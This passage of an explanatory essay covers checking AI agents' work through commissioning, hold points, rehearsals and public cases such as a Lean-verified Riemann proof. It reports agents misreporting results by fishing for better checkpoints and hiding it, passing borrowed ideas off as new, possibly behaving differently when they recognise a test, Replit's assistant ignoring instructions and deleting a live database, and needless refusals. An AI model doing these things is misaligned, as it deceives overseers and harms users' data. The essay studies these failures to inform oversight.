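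Producing that evidence was much harder. Guo and colleagues built a system in which a model wrote new tests for each patch and unresolved cases went to the smallest reviewer. The system rejected 76% of the faulty patches but also 66% of the correct ones. Rejecting a patch because it failed a new test was right 82% of the time. Accepting a patch because it passed was right only 30% of the time, and since 26% of all the patches were correct, a single passed test was almost no evidence that a patch was correct.

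Reviewers need knowledge of the organisation as well as skill. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment on 800 changes to a large company's private code, and the AI reviewers' performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The billing company's undocumented discount is an extreme case, because a program that omits it contains no suspicious line. A clerk who remembers the promotion but can't read code would review that point better than a stronger model.

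Sometimes no person involved could have done the work themselves. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who directed an agent to build a healthcare platform that went into real use. The operator could not realistically read all the code, and so depended on automated checks and reviewing agents.

### More work than anyone can read

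Agents also produce more than their reviewers have time to check. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that agents' patches are consistently longer than the reference solutions to the same problems. They add that tests written by the agent don't reduce the burden much, because someone must check whether the tests reflect what the user wanted. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per change rose 91% for teams that used AI heavily. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to reread everything after each correction, since the agent might have altered something else.

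Many projects hand the review to another agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes in popular open-source projects. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, 59% had reviews only from agents and 10% only from people, although people may have read other changes without leaving a comment.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human approval of agents' code has become a formality, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. It proposes that an independent agent do the reviewing and that people step in only when agents report doubts or a change is risky enough. The description of human reviewers fits what developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues. But the proposal depends on agents to report doubts when they should, and their estimates after finishing a job are often a poor guide to whether it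 succeeded. The reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study approved about half or more of the wrong patches they saw.

The billing migration is risky enough to need review by a person under either view. If the company has one engineer free for two days, reading the whole migration program would be a poor use of the time. A critic could search the program for faults and report each one as a specific customer whose new invoice is wrong, so that the engineer can confirm the error in minutes. The engineer could use the remaining time to ask the longest-serving billing clerks which customers have never paid the normal price.

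## Commissioning in engineering and rehearsals for agents

A reviewer who first sees the migration when it is finished may have little time to get faults corrected. Engineers check a building or a chemical plant throughout the project, because they build it only once and a fault behind a finished wall is expensive to reach. They call this *commissioning*. ICC's *Commissioning Process Fundamentals* quotes an American standard that defines it as "a quality-focused process for enhancing the delivery of a project". At every step, from planning to maintenance, people check whether the building's systems meet the owner's requirements and record what they find.

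### Requirements, checklists and an independent authority

*HVAC Commissioning*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, begins with the *owner's project requirements*. This document sets out what the building must do and how people will use it, with measurable criteria. The designers respond with a *basis of design*, which records the calculations, assumptions and choices they rely on to meet those requirements. A reviewer can then compare the two documents before construction begins.

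The billing company could require the new system to charge every customer the same amount as the old one, to the cent. The agent's basis of design would list each pricing rule the agent intends to carry over. A clerk who remembers the old discount could notice, without reading any code, that it is missing from the list.

A *commissioning authority* leads the process for the owner, and ASHRAE wants this person or firm to be independent of the designers. An authority that works through the designer or the contractor often has to report every problem to that firm and the owner at the same time. The billing company can apply the same rule by having a reviewing agent send its findings directly to a person, not through the agent whose work it reviews.

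Owners rarely pay to commission everything. According to ASHRAE, they tend to choose systems that have often performed badly at handover, are critical to the building's purpose, would be costly to repair later, or could endanger people. By the first three criteria, the billing company would concentrate on date conversion, invoice amounts and anything that sends messages to customers.

During construction, the contractor fills in a *construction checklist* to confirm that the right components are on site, correctly installed and working. Some authorities then recheck a sample, typically 2% to 20% of the items. If more than about 10% of the sample is faulty, the contractor has to check the rest. Suppose the authority samples 20 of 400 items and orders a full check if it finds at least three faults. This rule leads to a full check about four times in five if a fifth of all the items are faulty,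 but only about one time in three if a tenth are. ASHRAE describes sampling as a way to detect systemic problems.

### From the factory to full load

The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024) defines the later stages for the control systems of chemical plants and similar facilities. The billing equivalents are only rough.

| Stage | What engineers do | Billing equivalent |
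|---|---|---|
| Factory acceptance test | Show, usually at the vendor's site, that the system meets its specification | Run the migration program on invented customers |
| Site acceptance test | Show that the installation on site follows the specifications and instructions | Install the program on the company's own servers and check it there |
| Site integration test | Show that all the subsystems work together | Exchange test messages with the mail server and the bank |
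| Cold commissioning | Run the plant on water or another harmless substance | Convert a full copy of the data, with outgoing mail blocked |
| Hot commissioning | Run the real chemical process before starting production | Send real invoices to a few customers |

Commissioning in stages lets engineers find most faults while the damage is still small. For example, a loose pipe joint leaks water during cold commissioning instead of the acid it would leak during hot commissioning. After each acceptance or integration test, engineers keep a *punch list* of the problems found, with the correction, the person responsible and the completion date for each.

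Once the parts work, testers try the whole system. ASHRAE asks them to cover every mode of operation, including normal operation, emergencies, standby, high and low load, and seasonal extremes. They create these conditions by disconnecting the power, overriding a sensor reading or changing a schedule, then compare what happens with the expected response they wrote down beforehand. Recording ordinary operation for a few weeks is also useful, but ASHRAE says it can't replace these tests, which cover a much wider range of conditions. If the testers plan to collect results through the building's own control system, they first check that its sensors read correctly.

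The billing company can do the same on a copy. It could stop the import halfway and restart it, fill the disk, or supply the same bank file twice, and check each time that no payment disappears or is counted twice. It should also confirm that the agent's log matches what happened in the database before relying on it. Agent developers seem to do little such testing. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of the tests concerned security, performance, resilience and similar qualities, and most of those were about security. They add that today's agent frameworks rarely let a tester make a tool fail on purpose.

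Some conditions can't be produced on demand. If builders finish a building in winter, nobody can test the cooling at full load until the following summer, so the commissioning authority arranges a return visit. It may also come back a few months before the one-year warranty expires and interview the staff about problems.

The discount that first applies next spring is a problem of this kind. Software is easier to test than a building here, because the company can set the clock forward on copies of both billing systems and compare April's invoices months in advance. This works only if a copy of the old program can still run and the discount depends on the date rather than on something a clerk enters by hand each spring.

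### Points where work stops

A *hold point* is an agreed moment when work stops so that someone can decide whether it should go on. Designing Buildings' *Hold point* quotes a British guide that gives the example of testing pipes and cables before builders close the space around them. *Hold and Witness Points*, from the Australian builder Hutchies, distinguishes this from a *witness point*, where the assigned person may inspect the work but it can continue without them. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, uses hold points when operators build or refurbish a reactor. The operator submits documents showing that it has completed the required work, and it can't continue until the regulator's commission or a designated officer approves.

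Suppose the billing company's weekend runs from 8 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday. Restoring the old system took eight hours in a drill, and the company allows twelve to be safe, so the last useful hold point is 8 p.m. on Sunday. After that, the company can no longer safely restore the old system by Monday morning, even if nobody has decided to go ahead with the new one. The company also needs to set the standard for that decision in advance, such as no unexplained differences in the replayed invoices, because a tired manager on Sunday evening will be tempted to accept "nearly finished".

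An instruction to wait for approval does not reliably stop an agent. The company can enforce the hold point by withholding the password for the next stage until a named person has signed.

What the person signs also matters. Approving the agent's plan is an obvious early hold point, but Huo and colleagues cite a study of 10,000 agent runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than having no plan. At TSB, a hold point might have helped if it had required someone to sign for the decision to test only one data centre and explain why that was safe.

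### What commissioning finds in buildings

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have compiled the largest collection of commissioning results. Their 2009 data cover 643 non-residential buildings. Only about a third of the projects (122) had usable records of what the commissioning teams found, but those records list more than 10,000 deficiencies, an average of over 80 per project. For new buildings, the median cost of commissioning was 0.4% of the construction cost, and the median energy saving was 13%.

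Crowe, Mills and colleagues, in *Building Commissioning Costs and Savings Across Three Decades*, added 839 buildings to the earlier data, for a total of 1,482. For new buildings, commissioning cost 0.25% of construction costs in the newer sample, compared with 0.57% in the older one (first published as 0.4%). Crowe and colleagues suggest that the share may have fallen because teams became more experienced or because construction became more expensive.

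The 13% saving is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from only seven projects. Only 6% of the newer projects included an estimate of savings, which was too few to update the figure. A new building has no earlier energy bills, so someone has to model how much energy it would have used without commissioning.

Existing buildings provide more data, but the result depends heavily on which projects are included. The 2009 data originally gave a median saving of 16%. When Crowe and colleagues added energy figures for 64 projects sponsored by electricity companies, the median for the same period fell to 10%. In the newer sample, the median was 6%. Over both periods, ordinary projects in sponsored programmes saved 5%, compared with 14% for projects outside them.

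Two electricity companies supplied most of the newer data on existing buildings, and they sent every project from a given period. The newer data on new buildings came from 21 respondents affiliated with the Building Commissioning Association, who each sent one to five projects. These respondents could have chosen their best projects, and three of the seven researchers belong to the association. Selection could therefore explain part of the higher savings outside the sponsored programmes, although teams on those projects also had fewer restrictions on what they could work on.

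Neither collection includes a control group of similar buildings that were not commissioned. A building might use less energy after commissioning because fewer people work there. In the 2009 data, the most thorough projects saved nearly twice the overall median, but their owners may have paid for thorough work because their buildings had the most problems.

For the billing company, the deficiencies are better evidence than the savings, because a fault that an inspector has found is real with or without a control group. Professionals evidently complete buildings with dozens of faults that neither the owners nor the occupants have noticed. In one laboratory, none of the 163 fume hoods had a properly installed alarm. In a data centre, engineers had calculated that new equipment was saving 14.3% of the electricity, but a closer inspection showed no saving. After commissioning, the equipment saved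 19.2%.

We can't tell from the counts how many faults the inspectors missed. At one of the Berkeley laboratory's buildings, they found 48 deficiencies during construction and another 14 after people moved in. Some of the 14 may have developed later, but others may have been there during construction.

### Six stages for the billing migration

The company can give the agent more access as it gathers evidence:

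| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Customers whose bills don't match the price list | What the agent does once it can change data |
| Rehearsal on a copy | Conversion errors, missing steps and the time needed | Unexpected limits in the live mail server or bank connection |
| Small reversible batch | Whether real invoices and payments arrive | Faults that occur only at full volume |
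| Parallel run | Differences between the two systems' invoices over a month | Rules that apply in other months, and errors both systems share |
| Restoration drill | Whether the old system can return, and how quickly | How to take back an invoice that a customer has read |
| Cut-over | Whether everything works together under real load | Faults that first matter weeks later |

With read-only access, the agent can search twenty years of invoices for customers who paid less than the listed price. This is probably the easiest way for the company to find the forgotten discount. The limit should be set in the database account and not just in the instructions, which an agent can ignore, as Replit's assistant did. Permissions block only the actions they cover, so a read-only agent could still slow down the live database with enormous queries or copy customers' details somewhere they don't belong.

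For the rehearsal, Huo and colleagues recommend running the complete job in an environment as close as possible to the real one. They advise checking the final result and every file, database record and outside service the agent touched, and recording errors, delays and recoveries. This advice is part of a checklist, and they have not measured how much it helps. The benefit is still clear from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where an agent deleted its own file repository and the only consequence was one failed run.

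A copy of the billing database contains real email addresses, and perhaps working passwords for the bank, so the company has to block outgoing connections. Otherwise, the rehearsal could send thousands of people a second invoice. But with connections blocked, the rehearsal can't reveal faults in the mail server or the bank connection, so the company also needs the small batch.

A random batch of 50 customers would almost certainly miss those with the old discount, so it is better to choose unusual accounts on purpose, such as the oldest customer, one who received a refund and one who pays from abroad. The company's own employees are also good candidates, because they will report a wrong invoice and forgive it. But even a well-chosen batch of 50 would not expose a mail server that stops after 5,000 messages.

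In the parallel run, both systems calculate a month's invoices, but only the old one sends them. This is the closest the company can get to real use while mistakes still can't affect anyone outside it. Somebody has to explain every difference between the two sets of invoices, and some differences will be due to errors in the old system. The company must also fit the month-long run in before its fixed date and put new entries into both systems during that time.

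When a stage exposes a fault and the agent corrects it, passing results from earlier stages no longer apply to the corrected work. ASHRAE has testers repeat a test after a repair. For a database, it is safest to repeat the whole rehearsal on a fresh copy, because a change to a date rule, for example, could affect every balance.

### Why one clean rehearsal is weak evidence

Engineers test the same boiler that will later heat the building, but an agent that passes a rehearsal may make different choices in the real run because, as Huo and colleagues point out, its model generates words partly at random.

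The repeated runs in *CoworkerBench* give an idea of how well one success predicts another. The best agent succeeded on 61% to 73% of single attempts, depending on how often it solved the tasks on which its results varied. Once it had solved a task, another attempt at the same task succeeded 82% to 84% of the time. One success was therefore evidence that the agent would succeed again, but about one repeat in six still failed.

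Even on easy questions, the best models are not fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four versions each, which differ in things such as names or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. When they tried each version four times, they got all 16 answers right for only 86% of the families on average.

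| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at each of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have given 16 right answers in a row only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Asking the same question again therefore revealed little compared with changing it. If Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the four versions had been unrelated, its chance of passing all four would have been 77.4%, only slightly below the actual 80.5%. In one family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version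 but little trouble with the other three.

This is a good reason to vary the rehearsals instead of repeating them. The copy the agent rehearses on and the live database on Friday evening are different versions of the same problem. The company could rehearse with data from the end of a quarter, a month that contains many refunds, and an import that stops partway through. A handful of such runs can't demonstrate high reliability, which would take dozens of independent trials, but they are more likely to expose a weakness than the same number of identical runs.

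The percentages themselves don't carry over to a migration. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, and kept a new version only if at least one model got it wrong too. This may make the versions seem less alike than ordinary variations would. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, a problem that hardly matters for a database. The models answered in one turn, without tools. An agent can notice an error message and try again, but it makes many more decisions, each of which can go wrong.

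The company should use the same settings in the rehearsal and the real run. GPT-6.2 Astra's score for whole families fell from 92.4% to 74.3% with less reasoning effort, so a manager who lowered the effort over the weekend to save money would be running a setup the company hadn't rehearsed. Some failures were refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, on harmless questions, and this alone lowered its score from 67.4% to 63.0%. A refusal during the real run could stop a migration that had gone smoothly in rehearsal.

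The best protection is to leave the agent fewer decisions to make that weekend. If the migration program is frozen before the rehearsal, the rehearsal tests the same program that will run, as with the boiler. The agent may still have to deal with surprises, so the company can require a signature before the agent changes the program.

### A way back, and actions without one

A backup is unproven until somebody has restored it. The drill should include starting the old system from the backup, using that system to send a test invoice, and timing the whole procedure. The agent's account must not be able to delete the backup, or a single bad command could destroy both the data and the backup.

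Going back also becomes harder once the new system is in use. Suppose the company finds a serious fault on Wednesday, after 3,000 payments have arrived. Restoring Friday's backup would erase those payments from its books, and customers who had paid would receive reminders. To go back safely, the company has to copy the new payments into the old system, which is a second migration in the opposite direction and needs its own rehearsal. At some point, correcting the new system will be less risky than returning to the old one, and the company should decide beforehand roughly when that will be.

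Other effects lie outside the database. The company can refund a wrong charge, but the customer's bank may already have added an overdraft fee. It can apologise for an invoice with somebody else's address on it, but the recipient has already seen the address.

The company can postpone many of these effects. If the new system puts Monday's invoices in a queue, staff can inspect them for two hours and delete the whole batch if something is wrong. Before the weekend, the company should list the actions the agent might take and mark the irreversible ones. The agent should need a person's approval for each irreversible action, but it can convert records on a copy any number of times without approval.

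### When the agent can tell the copy from the real system

Every copy differs from the real system. Its data are older, its servers may be slower or faster, and no clerks are using it. Clean results on the copy are therefore weaker evidence than clean results in real use, just as winter driving was weaker evidence about summer traffic. The billing company can't calculate how much weaker, but it can list the differences and look for another way to check each one. For example, the small batch tests the mail server, and a load test on the company's real servers tests their speed.

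An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a rehearsal from easily found clues, such as a server with "test" in its name, a clock that is a month slow, or mail that never leaves. The change in behaviour may be innocent. An agent that knows it is working on a copy might sensibly delete a table and rebuild it, since this is quick and harmless there. If it does the same on the live system, out of habit or because it mistakes that system for a copy, the table is lost. Less innocently, a program that recognises test input, like some of those in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, could pass the rehearsal and then fail in real work.

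The company can remove the obvious clues and give the agent the same instructions for the copy as for the live system, including the rule against deleting tables. It can compare the agent's commands in the rehearsal with its commands for the small real batch. If they differ in ways that the data don't explain, the rehearsal was poor evidence about the real run. With a frozen program, an engineer can also search the code for steps that depend on the server's name, the date or a particular customer. Some of those steps will be legitimate, since the forgotten discount also depends on a date.

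## Reports of one-off projects and how they were judged

Agents have already completed one-off projects that people then judged in public. Some of these verdicts deserve more trust than others, because a computer could check one result completely, while others needed an expert to read and judge them.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a known formula. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that came out of work with the company's model, Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and would take more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night. Yet the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

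They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows by a fixed rule from definitions, axioms or earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. As with the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36, the past record of whoever produced the answer, in this case Claude, has no effect on whether it is correct.

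Lean's kernel checks only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. People must still check that the statement is the right one and that nobody has added an extra axiom. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, lists four questions to ask about any such proof. It appeared eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so the Lean and Mathlib communities already had a standard that nobody had tailored to this proof.

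| Question | What could go wrong | Check on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is easier to prove than the real hypothesis | Experts had vetted the statement |
| Does the code compile? | Files are missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove that statement? | The final theorem differs from the vetted one | Two independent programs compared them |
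| Is the proof valid? | A faulty kernel accepts a wrong step | Several independent checkers examined it |

### Getting the statement right

The formal statement is that wherever the zeta function is zero, the real part of its input is 1/2, except at the inputs −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the input 1, where the function has no finite value. A number theorist can compare this with a textbook in a minute, if "zeta function" has its usual meaning in the code. The code takes its definition from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that people check carefully. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files used in the check were identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed a definition.

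Mistakes in formal statements can be hard to see. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This mistake would do little harm, because no proof of the false statement would compile. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, it would apply to no numbers, and a valid proof would take one line.

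The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already contained everything needed to state it. To state the classification of finite simple groups, the AI company Axiom had to rely on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups. The strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

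Sometimes the statement is correct but isn't the one that readers care about. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its main formal theorem is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the main result. The billing company could make the same mistake if it accepted a report that "all tests passed" without asking what the tests were.

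### Extra axioms and faulty checkers

Lean lets an author declare an axiom, which the kernel then accepts without proof, so anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by declaring it as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and Alpöge's theorem uses only the three standard ones: logically equivalent statements are equal, an element can be chosen from any non-empty collection, and equivalent objects can be treated as the same. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also had every source file scanned for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and found no errors in any of the machine checks.

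The remaining concern is Lean's kernel itself. In August 2026 Lean's developers published two reports on bugs in it, and AI had become very good at finding such bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls people wondering whether an agent might exploit one instead of producing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but the worry was reasonable given how often agents had cheated on programming tests.

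The main defence is to have several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages, because they are unlikely to share a bug. A newer one, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche could still go wrong if the compiler that built it has a bug. Breitner therefore had AI translate it into Rust, which uses a different compiler. The checks also ran on an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered.

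Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, and both Rubinstein and Sutherland used it to run their checks. The official kernel and two older checkers, written by other people, also accepted the proof, and dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Without these further checks, a sceptic could have suspected a shared fault in the work that involved Claude.

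Independent checkers also need hardware that can run the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to vouch for the code until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, Sutherland published the exported file and instructions for checking it. Con-leche took just over three minutes and needed about 50 gigabytes of memory, which many universities could provide.

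### Correct but not yet explained

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's checks covered all five main theorems, including a generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted it the next day, after five hours of work on Rubinstein's computers.

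Mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true, which no proof checker can explain. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November had 265 pages and reduced the problem to thirteen further claims without fully proving any of them, so the guide alone would leave the Riemann hypothesis open. The Lean proof settles whether the theorem is true, but a client who had ordered an explanation would not have one yet.

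### Two research questions and their original authors

A proof checker can't decide whether research is worth publishing, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. The graders had spent months on the same questions, and their findings weren't on the web, so the agents couldn't look them up.

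One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it is suited to. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computers for its experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical fault that needed a person was a bug in the harness. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The resulting papers were poor, and the researchers scored them 2 and 1 on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

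Both agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

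A reviewing agent read the drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When a more lenient AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited that in their final reports. The reviewing agent's record doesn't establish that it was a good judge. Kirgis and colleagues note that it had only bad papers to judge, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good on those.

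### How much the authors' verdict is worth

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers who designed the study were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and published the reviews, so others can judge whether the reviews were fair.

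Blind review would remove the first problem but add a lot of noise. When two committees at the same conference, NeurIPS, reviewed the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Scores of 1 and 2 are far enough from acceptance that some bias in the reader probably didn't change the outcome. A verdict of "borderline" would have been much harder to interpret.

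Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, except that this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The failures were therefore not limited to one model or harness. Both models are now outdated, and newer ones may do better.

### A research result with a number attached

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which success was easier to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that people had recently invented and the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

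Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. That may be weak evidence of what Fable 5 could do without restrictions, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues mention these limits in explaining why they didn't test Fable 5.

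The agents' reports made both methods look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would sometimes produce a higher score. For example, if a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true value on average. Fable 5 wrote during its work that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol's report left them out. Both reports also presented borrowed ideas as new.

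Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of deception in their agents' logs and found no significant cases. Their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. Perhaps this is because Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score, while theirs had to satisfy a reader, though the models and instructions also differed. In both studies, people used the logs to learn what the agents had actually done, so the billing company should keep its agent's logs and shouldn't count the agent's closing report as an independent check.

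Newer models also took Epoch AI's test, but they had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, without saying so. None matched the original result even with this advantage, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

### A compiler and a deleted database

Software is usually harder to check than a proof and easier to check than a research paper. Compilers are unusually easy to test, because thousands of C programs already exist and other compilers can supply the right answers. Even so, Claude's C Compiler passed its established test suite and then lost points on held-out tests because it accepted faulty programs. Someone compiling only correct code might never have noticed. The first result was accurate for the programs in the suite but overstated how well the compiler worked overall.

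Kirgis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which an agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. The release shows that the agent could complete every step, which many people would not have expected, but people would have to use the app to determine whether it was any good.

When Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database, the failure was obvious without a test suite. Deleted records are at least as easy to check for as a wrong step in a proof. But a wrong proof does no harm before someone checks it, whereas the deletion had done its damage before anyone could look. Only restricted access could have prevented the deletion, and only a backup could have limited the loss.

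In a similar but smaller incident in Kirgis and colleagues' study, an agent saved an access token, which works like a password, among its project files. Deleting the file isn't enough because someone may already have copied the token. Its owner also has to cancel it.

| Project | How completely people could check it | Whether they could undo an error |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann proof | Every step, once people had confirmed the statement | Yes, by withdrawing the proof |
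| Two research papers | Expert judgement, with no exact standard | Yes, apart from the money and time |
| New training method | A measured gain, plus logs to explain it | Yes, by not using the method |
| C compiler | Only the programs tested | Mostly, by switching to another compiler |
| Live database | Completely, but only after the deletion | Only with a usable backup |

The billing migration is most like the compiler in how well the company can test it, and most like the database in what a mistake could destroy.

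### Why cases don't add up to a success rate

A company would learn very little from counting how many of fifty such stories ended well, because people publish what is remarkable. They would write about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a deleted database, but hardly anyone would write about a migration that finished a day late with forty wrong invoices, which is more typical of office work.

Selective reporting can make even a weak system look good. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers for review and announce only the ones that succeed. If each paper independently has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has a 64% chance of at least one acceptance.

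Selective reporting doesn't weaken the Riemann proof. People have checked it completely, and the theorem would still follow from the axioms even if Claude had failed on a hundred other famous problems. But leaving out those failures would greatly distort an estimate of how likely Claude was to solve the next problem.

The two research studies are less exposed to selective reporting, because the researchers chose the tasks before they knew the results and published failures. But both studies are small. If two independent attempts both fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 78% by the usual 95% standard, because an agent with that rate would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The logs are more informative than the count of successes and failures. In them, agents dropped ideas after weak tests and responded to serious criticism by adding caveats. The billing company can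 watch for both behaviors during its rehearsal.

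## Combining the evidence into one decision

The billing company can combine what it has learned about its own migration, even though published cases can't give it a success rate. To do this, it needs a starting probability and, for each check, estimates of how often sound work would produce the result it saw and how often flawed work would.

### Updating the odds

The figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose the record of earlier migrations gives a 60% chance that this one will be sound. The *odds* are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they start at 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The agent then reports high confidence, as it does in 85% of successes and 72% of failures. Dividing 85% by 72% gives the *likelihood ratio*, 1.18. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

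new odds = old odds × P(result | sound work) / P(result | flawed work)

The new odds are 1.77. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is now 64%. The company repeats the update for each further result.

| Evidence | Seen in sound work | Seen in flawed work | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the work is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier migrations | | | | 60% |
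| High stated confidence | 85% | 72% | 1.18 | 64% |
| Passed acceptance test | 98% | 30% | 3.27 | 85% |
| Clean rehearsal | 95% | 40% | 2.38 | 93% |

High confidence adds only four points because overconfident agents also report it before failures. The acceptance test adds 21 points, mainly because it rejects 70% of flawed work. If it passed flawed work as often as sound work, 98% of the time, a pass would not change the estimate. A failed test would change the estimate far more than a pass does. Its likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.70, which would lower the chance of success from 64% to about 5%.

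*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, known as Good's measure, to judge how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. It is hard to find the percentages of sound and flawed work that the test passes. Planted errors can show how much flawed work gets through, but they may be easier to catch than real ones. If the test actually passes half of all flawed work, the final figure is 89% instead of 93%.

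### When two checks miss the same faults

The last step in the table assumes that the rehearsal passes only 40% of flawed work, even when that work has already passed the acceptance test. This is optimistic because a fault that the test missed is probably hard to see, like the forgotten discount, and the people who judge the rehearsal may overlook it for the same reason.

Suppose instead that 80% of the flawed work that passed the test also passes the rehearsal. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, and the final probability is 87%. Out of 1,000 such migrations, about 475 sound ones would still get through all the checks, but the number of flawed ones that do would rise from 35 to 69.

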